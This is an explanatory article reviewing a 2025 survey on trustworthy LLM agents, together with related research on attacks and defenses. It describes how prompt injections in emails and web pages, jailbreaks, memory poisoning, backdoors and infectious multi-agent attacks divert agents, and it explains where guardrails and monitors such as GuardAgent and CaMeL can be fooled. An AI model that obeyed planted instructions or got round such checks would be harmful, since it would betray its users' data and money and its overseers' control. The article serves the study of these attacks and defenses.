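# "A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents" (Yu et al., 2025): its classification of threats and defenses, and its reception

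## What the survey is and how it sorts threats

*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (2025), by Miao Yu, Fanci Meng and colleagues, reviews research on how people attack, defend and test LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) with memory and tools that let it carry out tasks in several steps. The review also covers multi-agent systems, in which several agents exchange messages to do a task. Yu and colleagues call their classification scheme TrustAgent.

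### An email assistant as an example

An email assistant might consist of a language model, a store of the user's documents and a function that sends messages. If the user asks it to find the terms agreed with a caterer and confirm them, the model searches the documents and reads the retrieved passages together with the request before it answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model then drafts a reply and calls the send function. If one agent does the searching and another does the drafting, the assistant is a multi-agent system.

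*What Guides the Agent?* (2026) expresses this as y = F(q, C), where q is the user's request, C is everything that comes in from outside (documents, tool descriptions, results of earlier steps), and y is the set of tool calls that the agent F makes. Both q and C reach the model as text, so the agent has no reliable way to tell information it should read from a command it should carry out. *A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (Sun et al., 2026) calls this "instruction–data conflation". If the caterer's email contains a line addressed to the assistant, the model may obey it as though the user had written it.

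That attack is a prompt injection. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) notes that attackers can hide such instructions in websites, emails and reviews. The attack can harm the user or leak private data. *What Guides the Agent?* calls this kind of agent "honest but vulnerable" because it doesn't aim to betray the user but misreads what it finds.

Other attacks target other parts of the assistant. A jailbreak is input written to make the model ignore its safety training, and the attacker may be the user. Memory poisoning plants false or harmful text in the document store, where the assistant later finds it and treats it as fact. A backdoor is a hidden behavior, planted in advance, that a particular trigger sets off. An infectious attack spreads from one agent to the next through their normal messages. Developers respond with guardrails, which are separate filters, models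 or agents that check an agent's inputs, outputs or planned actions. Researchers commonly measure attacks and defenses by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Publication

Yu and colleagues submitted *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* to the preprint server arXiv on 12 March 2025. The final version appeared in August 2025 in the proceedings of KDD '25, a data-mining conference in Toronto, on pages 6216–6226. Its twelve authors are from Squirrel AI Learning, Salesforce, the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, Nanyang Technological University and Rutgers University. The arXiv version lists 148 references, three of which are duplicates.

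The authors keep a public list of these papers on GitHub, sorted by the scheme, and they prepared a tutorial for the same conference. The draft programme on the tutorial's page has forty minutes on the scheme, an hour on the internal parts of an agent and forty minutes on everything outside the agent.

The name TrustAgent can cause confusion because an earlier paper, *TrustAgent* (Hua et al., 2024), used it for a working system that adds safety knowledge and checks before, during and after an agent makes a plan. Yongfeng Zhang is an author of both papers, and the survey cites the earlier one, but they otherwise share only the name and the general subject.

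### Six modules, three kinds of work, five dimensions

Yu and colleagues sort the literature along three axes. The main one is the module, the part of the agent system that the research concerns. The three intrinsic modules are the agent's model (which they call the brain), memory and tools. The three extrinsic modules are other agents, the environment and users. Within each module, they separate work on attacks, defenses and evaluation.

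| Module | In the email assistant | Kinds of attack | Kinds of defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | The language model | Jailbreak, prompt injection, backdoor | Alignment training, filters that use one model, shields made of several agents |
| Memory | The document store (long-term) and the current conversation (short-term) | Poisoning, privacy leakage, misuse over several turns | Detecting bad passages, rewriting the query, intervening in the output |
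| Tools | The search and send functions | Manipulating tool calls, abusing tools against outsiders | Two guardrail systems, with no further division |
| Other agents | A separate searching or drafting agent | Cooperative and infectious attacks | Collaboration between agents, control of who talks to whom |
| Environment | The mail server and the web | No general division; sorted by field of use | No general division; sorted by field of use |
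| Users | The person making requests | Discussion only | Discussion only |

The survey does not apply all of its axes to the environment and users, which are at the bottom of the table. It groups existing solutions for the environment by setting because it describes them as too fragmented to sort by technique. The physical settings are robotics, driving and industrial control, and the digital ones are networks, healthcare, finance and social media. The discussion of users is short because, according to the survey, its earlier parts already cover most of the relevant work.

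The remaining axis is what "trustworthy" means. An appendix defines five dimensions:

- Safety is the prevention of harmful actions or outputs, including protection against adversaries and system failures.
- Privacy is the protection of users' data and autonomy, including against leaks through messages between agents.
- Truthfulness is the accurate and reliable generation of information, without misinformation spreading from agent to agent.
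- Fairness is the impartial treatment of users and an equitable allocation of resources. One of the authors' examples of unfairness is a financial system in which the more capable agents take up most of the access to a shared service.
- Robustness is stable performance in varied environments, under uncertainty and under attack.

The authors name accountability, ethics, transparency and explainability as further concerns but do not count them among the five. The five are fairly conventional. The position paper *On the Research Priority of Trustworthiness Risks in LLM-based Agents* uses the same five and adds ethics as a sixth.

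This axis is the least consistent of the three. The appendix uses PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants malicious text in a document store, to illustrate a privacy risk, while the section on memory treats the same kind of attack as a threat to truthfulness. CORBA, an attack that drains a multi-agent system's resources, appears as an example of a truthfulness problem, though it seems to fit better under robustness. After the introduction, the main text hardly mentions fairness except as an aim for future work on users. Readers looking for research on a given topic will find it much more easily through the modules.

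The survey divides trustworthiness into intrinsic and extrinsic, and generally sorts an attack by the part it affects. Suppose the email assistant opens a web page to check the caterer's address, and the page contains hidden instructions. The attack comes from the environment, which is an extrinsic module, but the survey classes this kind of prompt injection as intrinsic because the part that goes wrong is the model, which it calls the brain. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) sorts threats by their source instead. Endogenous threats come from flaws in the agent, exogenous ones from outside adversaries, and interaction threats from feedback between the agent and its surroundings. By those definitions, the web-page attack would presumably be exogenous.

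Even the rule of sorting threats by the affected part has an exception. Tool abuse, in the survey's terms, means using an agent's tools to attack another target, such as a website. The survey classifies this attack under tools, one of the intrinsic modules, even though the tools work as intended and the victim is outside the system.

### What the authors claim to add

Yu and colleagues point out that memory, tools and other agents make a language model more capable, but each also gives attackers another way in. They argue that earlier surveys had not kept up with these risks, and they compare their own with seven of them.

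Two of the seven earlier surveys, by Liu and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues, cover only language models. Liu's group divides trustworthiness into seven categories and concentrates on guidelines for alignment, while Huang's group uses six and concentrates on benchmarks. The other five concern agents. Yu and colleagues' comparison table lists Li and colleagues and Wang and colleagues as covering only attacks, He and colleagues and Deng and colleagues as covering attacks and defenses, and Gan and colleagues as covering attacks, defenses and evaluation. Yu and colleagues say their survey is new in combining a division by module with coverage of attacks, defenses and evaluation, several dimensions of trust, and a range from single models to multi-agent systems.

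The combination does seem to have been new, or at least rare, in March 2025. Yu et al.'s claim that certain earlier agent surveys address only the issues that arise from the model as brain, and overlook the other modules, is harder to accept. One of those surveys, *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), has a section on threats specific to agents, including the poisoning of an agent's knowledge base, with PoisonedRAG as an example, and third-party tools that secretly pass on a user's data. In Yu et al.'s classification, these fall under memory and tools. A later section discusses how threats affect other agents.

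Gan and colleagues (2024) had already identified a weakness in sorting threats by module. In *Navigating the Risks*, they found that classifying threats by module or by stage of operation shows clearly where attacks come from but works poorly for threats that cross the boundaries. Privacy leakage, for example, originates in what the language model has memorized but happens at the output. Goal hijacking, in which an attacker replaces the agent's task with another, can occur when the agent takes in a request or when it handles outside data. Yu and colleagues cite this paper but do not address the weakness.

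### Two other ways to divide the field

He and colleagues instead separate threats that agents inherit from the language model from threats specific to agents. The inherited threats include technical weaknesses, such as hallucination (output that is unreliable or does not fit its source), and deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks and the extraction of training data. The agent-specific threats are knowledge poisoning, which corrupts what the agent learns or looks up; functional manipulation, which diverts the intermediate steps of a task; and output manipulation, which steers the agent's reasoning towards a result the attacker wants.

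The survey illustrates these threats with Eva, a simulated shop assistant. Poisoned knowledge leads Eva to give customers dangerous cleaning advice, a manipulated tool sends their personal details to a stranger, and a backdoor makes Eva promote a particular brand of shoes with invented special offers.

This division helps people decide where to put effort, since a better model should reduce the inherited threats but may do little about the rest. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that about half of the attacks in the literature are native to agents. The others are inherited from the underlying model or are amplified versions of its problems.

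The amplified attacks in that middle category are hard to place in He's division, and prompt injection is the obvious example. He and colleagues list it among the inherited threats. But under functional manipulation, they describe a health application in which an agent reads a doctor's review, finds an instruction planted there and books an appointment the user never asked for. That is also a prompt injection, and it can do its damage only if the agent has tools. The journal version of December 2025 keeps the division but also matches the inherited threats to components of the agent, such as its instructions, knowledge and memory, which makes the classification closer to a modular scheme.

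Deng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents Under Threat*, organize the field by what makes agents hard to secure. They name four "knowledge gaps":

- User inputs come in several steps and are unpredictable. A request may be vague, or the user may be malicious.
- Internal execution is complex, and much of it is hard to observe, so problems can go unnoticed.
- Operating environments vary, and an agent that is safe in one may behave differently in another.
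- Agents deal with outside entities that they have no good reason to trust.

The gaps correspond to places in the system. Deng and colleagues discuss perception (the intake of user and other input) under the first, the model and its actions under the second, the environment under the third, and other agents and memory under the fourth. They classify memory differently from Yu's group, defining it as an external resource because most of its security risks arise when an agent retrieves material from outside. Deng's group therefore treats a poisoned file in the email assistant's document store as a problem of untrusted outsiders, while Yu's group treats it as a problem of the agent's own memory. Both classifications are defensible, because the assistant's owner controls the store and can clean it, but other people wrote many of the documents in it.

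*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey from September 2026, still uses the four gaps to explain where agents' vulnerabilities come from. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) is more skeptical. It argues that operating systems research dealt with these same problems over past decades, and that applying this existing knowledge is better than building new frameworks from scratch.

### Attacks that cross the lines

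Agent Smith, an attack that Gu and colleagues published in 2024, is a good test for any of these schemes. It uses a single manipulated image that spreads through a population of agents that can process pictures. Yu and colleagues cite it as a jailbreak of the brain, as memory poisoning and as an infectious attack between agents. Each description is accurate, because the image overrides the model's safety training, sits in an agent's memory and spreads through the agents' exchanges. Deng and colleagues list the same paper under perception in their summary table.

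Like Agent Smith, other papers appear in more than one part of the survey. Evil Geniuses, an attack that uses a team of agents, is listed under both the brain and other agents. So is AutoDefense, a defense made of cooperating agents, while the guardrail system GuardAgent is listed under the brain, tools and healthcare. This repetition does little harm in a reading list and may even help, since someone interested in memory will find Agent Smith under that heading. But it means readers can't judge how much research each module has attracted by counting its entries. The survey also has no rule for when to list a paper more than once.

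The survey is also inconsistent about which attacks it covers. It leaves out what it calls misalignment attacks, such as fine-tuning a model (training it further) to break its alignment, because attackers typically lack access to an agent's internal parameters. Yet it includes backdoors, which it defines as triggers inserted during training. Lack of access does not justify this difference. An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the victim's system, by corrupting training data or publishing a tampered model, but an attacker can also publish a model with its safety training removed. The survey even includes BadAgent, whose backdoors, as Sun and colleagues describe them, enter the model during instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning. In practice, the survey separates the two kinds of attack by their purpose.

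Sun and colleagues deal with the overlaps more directly. The August 2026 version of their survey divides attacks into those on the agent's interaction with the outside world, those on its internal reasoning and memory, and those on collaboration between agents. They say that one attack may pass through all three classes. Malicious content can come in through a tool, poison the agent's memory and then spread to other agents. They classify an attack by its "initial or dominant compromise point" and discuss its spread separately where it matters.

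This gives each attack one main place, which makes a count by class meaningful and settles simple cases. A hidden instruction on a web page belongs with the external attacks, whatever the model does next. But the rule allows sorting by the initial point "or" the dominant one, and gives no way to choose when they differ. In the example of the malicious tool, the initial point is the tool, while the dominant one could well be the memory or the other agents. Sun's group places Agent Smith under memory, but places Prompt Infection, a similar attack that spreads through text, under collaboration between agents, although by the group's own description the malicious instructions first arrive through external resources. Both placements are defensible, but they rely on different halves of the rule.

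A defender also learns little from a single label about where to intervene. An attack like Agent Smith works only if the model accepts the image, the memory stores it and the other agents receive it, so a defense at any of those points might stop it. Yu's three entries are therefore more informative here than Sun's one, provided the reader notices that all three describe the same attack.

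## Threats and defenses inside the agent: model, memory and tools

*A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* gives most defenses a line or two, usually without results. The original papers show that some defenses work much better than others. Most of these papers date from 2024 and report tests on models that have since been replaced. Their figures are useful for comparing methods but don't show how often an attack would succeed against a current agent.

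### The model

The survey lists three classes of attack on the agent's model. Jailbreaks can make the model give harmful answers or reveal its hidden instructions and training data. Prompt injections, which can be placed in images and audio as well as text, can divert the agent to an attacker's task or trap it in pointless repetition. Backdoors either change the final output or corrupt the reasoning behind it while leaving the output the same.

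The defenses also fall into three families: alignment training, single-model filters and multi-agent shields. The survey's examples of alignment training include giving agents built-in rewards for respecting human values, fine-tuning them on simulated social situations and learning a user's preferences from past edits. These methods aim to make agents behave as people want, but the survey reports no tests of them against attackers.

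The survey lists StruQ, a defense against prompt injection, as a single-model filter. In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) compare prompt injection to a flaw in early payphones, which carried control signals on the same line as the caller's voice. Anyone with a toy whistle that produced the right tone could make free calls. Phone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, but language models still take instructions and data through the same one.

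StruQ separates instructions from data with an ordinary program and a specially trained model. The program puts the instruction and the data in different sections of the input, with reserved markers between them, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data. The model is fine-tuned to follow only the instruction section. Chen and colleagues left half of the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they added a stray instruction to the data of any example that included data, and trained the model to answer only the original instruction.

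StruQ was tested on two small models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 tasks with an injected command to print a set phrase. The best handwritten attacks succeeded 96% of the time against the undefended models, but none succeeded more than 2% of the time against StruQ. Attacks that a program optimizes for each task were more successful. The strongest, which requires access to the model's internals, worked 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral, down from 97% and 99% without the defense. Another, which uses a second language model to refine the attack, worked 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral. StruQ had little effect on the quality of the models' ordinary answers.

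Chen and colleagues suggest that the model didn't fully learn to resist tailored injections because it was trained only on generic ones. They add that OpenAI's later "instruction hierarchy", used in GPT-4o mini, extends the same idea to more levels of trust. Calling StruQ a "filter" is slightly misleading because the survey defines a single-model filter as an external model that monitors the agent's inputs and outputs, whereas StruQ retrains the model that performs the task. This makes it closer to alignment training.

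*AutoDefense* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defends against jailbreaks by using several agents, run on separate models, to check each response before the user sees it. These agents don't see the user's prompt, because a prompt that tricked the main model might trick them too. One agent works out the intention behind the response, another infers what request could have produced it, and a third judges whether it is harmful. If the third agent judges it harmful, the system sends a refusal instead.

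Zeng and colleagues used jailbreaks to put 390 harmful questions to GPT-3.5, collected five responses to each, and used 1,000 harmless exchanges for comparison. With the small model Llama-2-13B in all the checking roles, the attack success rate fell from 55.74% to 7.95%. The system wrongly blocked 6.76% of the harmless responses. In a separate timing test, a check took about seven seconds.

Whether the shield needs several agents is less clear. A single agent following the same steps reduced attack success to 9.44%, in less than half the time. With five of the nine models that Zeng and colleagues tried as checkers, attacks succeeded more often against three agents than against one. The extra agents were more useful for reducing false alarms, which fell with seven of the nine models. But with Llama-2-7B, three agents stopped all but 3.13% of attacks and wrongly blocked 37.32% of harmless responses.

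*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) points to the need to test such systems on newer models and a wider range of jailbreaks. AutoDefense also checks only text, but an agent can cause harm through actions such as sending an email. A defense for agents would therefore need to check actions before they happen.

### Memory

Memory poisoning plants text that can keep misleading an agent until someone finds and removes it, which makes the attack especially hard to notice. Privacy leakage is the theft of data from the agent's long-term memory. Memory misuse exploits the current conversation to weaken the model's safety training over several turns.

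The survey divides the defenses into detection, prompt modification and output intervention. Prompt modification mainly protects privacy by rewriting the user's query, or adding security instructions to it, so that the agent won't disclose the contents of its memory. Detection and output intervention can both protect against poisoning, but at different points.

*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a detection method that relies on the observation that poisoned documents written for the same question tend to resemble one another. It converts each retrieved document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sorts the embeddings into two clusters. It removes a suspiciously tight cluster but checks how many words the documents share, to avoid discarding clean ones. The model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with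 the remaining documents and discards material that conflicts or seems irrelevant.

The survey mentions only the clustering, but the comparison with the model's own knowledge matters more when there is just one poisoned document. In a test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended system using the model Mistral Nemo. Clustering alone reduced this to 54%, and both stages together reduced it to 13%. The second stage is designed for this case, because a single poisoned document has no others to cluster with. But its reliance on the model's knowledge suggests that TrustRAG would be weaker for the email assistant, whose model has no prior knowledge of what a caterer agreed to.

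RobustRAG, an output intervention from *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), limits how much influence any one document can have, without trying to identify the bad one. Suppose the user asks the email assistant who is catering a party, and it retrieves ten documents, one of them poisoned. The model answers from each document separately. Four documents don't mention the caterer, so it answers "I don't know" for those. Five name Rossi, and the poisoned one names Bianchi.

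The system then counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps a keyword if its count is at least min(0.2 × n, 3), where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". Here n is 6 and the threshold is 1.2, so the system keeps Rossi, which appears in five answers, and drops Bianchi, which appears in only one. The model gives its final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents again.

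Small changes to the example make the method fail:

| Clean documents naming Rossi | Poisoned documents naming Bianchi | Threshold | Does "Bianchi" survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 8 | 2 | 2.0 | Yes |

If both names survive, the model receives them in alphabetical order without their vote counts, so it has no good way to choose between them. With ten documents and these settings, the filter can remove a false name from one poisoned document only if at least five clean documents produce an answer. A false name given by two poisoned documents will always get through. Higher thresholds protect against more poisoned documents but also remove more correct keywords. The guarantee disappears when half the documents are poisoned.

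This method's guarantee holds against any attack within its limits. Because the attacker can add only a few votes, Xiang and colleagues can work out every set of keywords that might survive and check the model's answer to each. If all those answers are correct, nothing in the poisoned document can make the system answer wrongly. With one poisoned document in ten, they could guarantee correct answers for 26% to 38% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and dataset.

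The guarantee describes the worst case, and RobustRAG did better against two real attacks. It answered 55% to 72% of questions correctly, and the attacks succeeded at most 15% of the time. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, depending on the task and the version of the method.

Answering from each document separately also makes it harder to combine facts. Zhou and colleagues found that, without an attack, RobustRAG with Mistral Nemo was 54% accurate on HotpotQA, compared with 78% for ordinary RAG. Xiang and colleagues had tested only questions that a single document could answer, and suggested breaking harder questions into parts.

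### Tools

Besides tool abuse, the survey describes tool manipulation, which interferes with how an agent chooses or uses its tools, for example by adding a malicious tool or falsifying what a tool returns. Yu and colleagues found defenses "notably scarce" and named only GuardAgent and AgentGuard.

*GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng et al., 2024) uses one agent to check another's actions against rules that a developer writes in ordinary language. GuardAgent reads the user's request and the other agent's log, looks up similar past cases, plans how to check the rules, then turns the plan into code and runs it. The code either allows the action or blocks it and gives the reason.

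GuardAgent was tested on 316 requests to an agent that searches hospital records, where physicians, nurses and administrators are allowed to see different data. It judged at least 98.4% of the requests correctly with each of four underlying models. On 200 web tasks with rules such as requiring a driver's license to rent a car, its accuracy ranged from 83.5% to 93%.

Running code prevented some mistakes that a language model made when it judged requests directly. In one case, the model gave a nurse access to a diagnosis database, apparently to be helpful, although the rules prohibited it. Putting the rules in the hospital agent's own instructions worked even worse. With GPT-4, the agent then correctly completed only 3.2% of the requests it should have allowed.

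The paper's accuracy figures imply that GuardAgent wrongly blocked 14 of the 100 permitted web tasks with Llama 3.1 and 8 with Llama 3.3, although the paper reports that it had no effect on the other agents' performance. The tests contained ordinary requests that broke rules, but no attacks designed to fool GuardAgent. Since GuardAgent is itself a language model that reads the other agent's logs, a hidden instruction in those logs could presumably affect it too.

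Before anyone uses an agent, *AgentGuard* (Chen and Cong, 2025) asks it to identify dangerous combinations of its own tools and try them out in a controlled environment. The system then writes access rules to block them and repeats the tests. Chen and Cong tried this hackathon prototype on a single coding agent. The agent's model, GPT-4o, often wrote rules that referred to nonexistent file labels, so the system could apply very few of them. The survey mentions none of this, and its short list of tool defenses makes the field look more advanced than it was.

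Yu and colleagues propose reviewing tools before adding them to an agent and simulating their execution in isolation before running them for real. A review could catch a malicious tool, but it wouldn't stop a legitimate email tool from passing a malicious email to the agent. Simulation could reveal that the agent was about to send a document to a stranger, but a person or program would still have to recognize that as wrong.

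### How AgentDojo measures prompt injection

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that use tools to read material from outsiders. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every attacker goal in the same setting produces 629 tests.

In one banking test, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while a hidden instruction tells it to send money to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks what has changed in the simulated accounts. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

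AgentDojo reports three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of tests in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted attack success rate is the share of tests in which the attacker's goal is met.

Together, these measures show whether a defense blocks attacks by making the agent useless. In 2024, the models completed less than 66% of tasks when not under attack, and attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents. Adding a separate attack detector reduced that success rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

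These results are for models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, and mostly for generic attacks not tailored to a particular defense. Researchers still use the benchmark. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models from six providers on the benchmark's four settings to examine whether comparisons between models hold up when the test conditions change.

### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

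Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues write in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) that defenses are fragile when they depend on recognizing attacks. They cite 2025 research in which attackers got past published defenses by adapting to them. An alternative is to assume that a model will sometimes be fooled and to restrict what can happen next. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), takes this approach.

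CaMeL uses two language models. A planner reads the user's request and writes the steps as a program, without seeing any outside material. A quarantined model reads that material but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that these checks can block some unsafe actions even if an attack has corrupted the model's plan.

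For the email assistant, the planner might write a program that finds the caterer's message, extracts the terms and sends a confirmation. If the message contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it cannot forward anything. It could still return a false address for the confirmation. The interpreter would have a record that the address came from an outsider's email, and a suitable policy would block the confirmation.

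According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo while keeping performance comparable. This is stronger protection than an ordinary sandbox, which restricts the programs and services an agent can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that allows email will also allow an email that leaks private data. The same paper warns that it is difficult to prove in advance that information can't leak from CaMeL, because CaMeL writes its plans in a version of Python.

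CaMeL works poorly when the outside material determines what the agent should do. If the user says "do whatever the caterer asks", the planner can't write the steps without reading the email. Foerster and colleagues faced a more general form of this problem with agents that operate a computer through its screen. These agents normally look at the screen after every step, but a planner that does so is exposed to anything an attacker puts there.

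Their solution is to have the planner write a program in advance with branches for different possibilities, such as a login page or a cookie notice appearing. A quarantined model answers the program's questions about the screen, and the answers determine which branch to follow. These plans contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, and report that it retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is based on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defense, and a task counted as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. The system solved 28% of the tasks on the first attempt. It used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as the undefended agent, while a version that called the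 planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many.

The performance loss may shrink as models improve, because success depended mainly on the planner's quality. But the design guarantees only that the agent won't take actions outside its plan. An attacker can still mislead the quarantined model about what is on the screen and steer the agent down the wrong branch of its plan, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

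CaMeL's policies offer little help here because the same click might close a window or open a malicious website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and using a second model to verify the first model's interpretation. Their attacks got past both checks, and making the checks stricter caused more false alarms on harmless tasks.

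## Threats and defenses outside the agent: other agents, environments and users

### How an attack spreads between agents

An agent that resists attacks when working alone may still accept false information from another agent. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* divides attacks between agents into two kinds. In a cooperative attack, malicious agents work together against a target, for example by repeating the same falsehood to it in persuasive language. Infectious attacks spread from agent to agent. The cooperative category is loose, since it includes Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack in which a single agent intercepts and changes messages.

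Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, modeled an infectious attack much as epidemiologists model a disease. In each round, the agents form random pairs, in which one asks a question and the other answers. An infected questioner infects a healthy answerer with probability β, but answerers can't infect questioners. Each infected agent recovers with probability γ. If c is the infected share of the population, it changes at this rate:

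dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

The first term counts new infections. The chance that an infected questioner meets a healthy answerer is c(1 − c), and the term is divided by two because each chat involves two agents. The second term counts recoveries.

While infections are rare, each infected agent infects about β/2 others per round and recovers with probability γ. The attack therefore dies out if β ≤ 2γ. If β > 2γ, the share of infected agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β, however few were infected at the start.

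Suppose β is 0.8 and γ is 0.1. The infected share settles at 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 75%. Starting from one agent in a million, the attack reaches half the population in about 47 rounds. With a billion agents it needs only about 23 more, because the time grows with the logarithm of the population. Now suppose a defense reduces β to 0.3 and raises γ to 0.2. Since 0.3 is less than 0.4, the attack dies out. Neither change would be enough alone:

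| Infection rate β | Recovery rate γ | Long-run infected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0% |

In a simulation of a million agents running the model LLaVA-1.5, one infected agent led to the infection of nearly all the others within 27 to 31 rounds. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defense that meets the condition. Their model of the spread also assumes that agents are paired at random and that rates stay constant, whereas agents in a working team usually have fixed roles and partners.

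### Agents that check one another

The survey divides defenses into collaborative ones, in which agents check each other's work, and topological ones, which change who can send messages to whom. AutoDefense, the team of agents that reviews a model's responses, and BlockAgents, described in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), are both collaborative. In BlockAgents, a lead agent proposes an answer and the others debate it over several rounds. If a majority approves, the system adds the answer to a blockchain, a shared record that makes later tampering evident.

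If the email assistant worked this way, one compromised agent couldn't send a message without the others' approval. But the vote protects the user only if most of the voters are sound, and permanently recording a wrong decision doesn't correct it. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate systems that depend on a leader or on agents' own reports of their confidence. They propose a leaderless method in which agents repeatedly filter what they receive and refine their answers.

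*PsySafe* (2024) deals with attacks that give agents dark personality traits. An input filter failed to catch the attack prompts. Two other defenses, "Doctor" and "Police", reduced dangerous behavior. Doctor is meant to improve the agents' results on psychological assessments, and Police prompts them to reflect on their conduct more often.

### Cutting an agent's links

Topological defense treats the team as a graph, with agents as points and messages as links. The survey's main example is G-Safeguard, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested against prompt injection, memory poisoning and attacks through tools. Four of the paper's eight authors, including Miao Yu, also co-wrote the survey.

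After each round of conversation, G-Safeguard converts what each agent has written into an embedding and attaches it to that agent's point on the graph. It does the same for the messages along each link. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connected data, then combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that send it messages, and estimates the probability that the agent is under attack. In the next round, the system removes the outgoing links of suspect agents, so they can still receive messages but not send them.

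Suppose the email assistant's searching agent starts claiming that the caterer has changed bank accounts, and the drafting agent repeats the claim. The network's input includes both the agents' messages and who sent them to whom, which could help it trace the claim to the searching agent. A filter that examines one message at a time lacks this information.

Wang and colleagues use "attack success rate" for the share of agents whose output is malicious or wrong, so it includes ordinary mistakes. In one test, agents running DeepSeek-V3 answered common-sense questions and communicated through a central agent. The rate rose from 25% to 74% after three rounds without a defense, but only to 29% with G-Safeguard. A detector trained on teams of eight agents also worked on larger ones, reducing the rate from 51% to 12% in a team of 65.

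In tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents misbehaved with G-Safeguard than without it, by three to eight percentage points across all four team structures. The method also can't prevent the first agent from being compromised, because it needs a round of messages to analyze.

G-Safeguard learns from examples with labeled attackers, and a developer may not have such examples. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector on normal conversations only. It adds random noise to some agents' embeddings to imitate abnormal behavior, and the detector learns to separate these agents from the rest. In use, the detector flags the agents that least resemble the others.

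BlindGuard was usually less effective than G-Safeguard against the kinds of attack G-Safeguard was trained on. But when Miao and colleagues trained both on teams facing prompt injection and tested them on memory poisoning, BlindGuard did better in three of four team structures and tied in the fourth. In a chain of agents, for instance, 9% of the agents misbehaved with BlindGuard and 19% with G-Safeguard.

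These tests made detection easier than it would be in practice, because exactly three agents were malicious and each detector flagged the three most suspicious. A real team may have no attackers, and a detector that always flags someone would then silence harmless agents. BlindGuard looks for agents that differ from the rest, so it could also fail late in an attack, when the last agent with the right answer may be the one that stands out.

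### Repairing infected agents

Removing the original attacker's links may come too late, because agents that already believe the false information can keep spreading it. INFA-GUARD (Zhou, Lu et al., 2026) distinguishes attackers from the agents they have infected. It replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent it rates least suspicious, and uses a language model to remove malicious content from infected agents' replies. In terms of Gu's model, this raises the recovery rate and lowers the infection rate.

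The paper compares topological defenses with two collaborative ones. In Challenger, agents question each other's answers, and in Inspector, a separate agent reviews the messages. The table gives the share of agents that misbehaved after three rounds:

| Defense | Prompt injection, GPT-4o-mini | Prompt injection, Qwen3 | Memory poisoning, GPT-4o-mini | Memory poisoning, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
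| None | 59.3% | 79.3% | 38.3% | 44.0% |
| Challenger | 45.9% | 72.8% | 28.0% | 54.3% |
| Inspector | 26.9% | 76.3% | 25.5% | 34.0% |
| G-Safeguard | 31.7% | 26.3% | 18.0% | 13.3% |
| INFA-GUARD | 23.3% | 13.4% | 6.1% | 8.7% |

How well the collaborative defenses worked depended heavily on the model. Inspector more than halved the effect of prompt injection with GPT-4o-mini but hardly reduced it with Qwen3, and Challenger made memory poisoning worse with Qwen3. The topological defenses were more consistent. INFA-GUARD had the best result in each of these columns but not in every test, contrary to the paper's claim. Against tool attacks on Qwen3, another defense, AgentSafe, left 0.3% of agents misbehaving, compared with 3.7% for INFA-GUARD.

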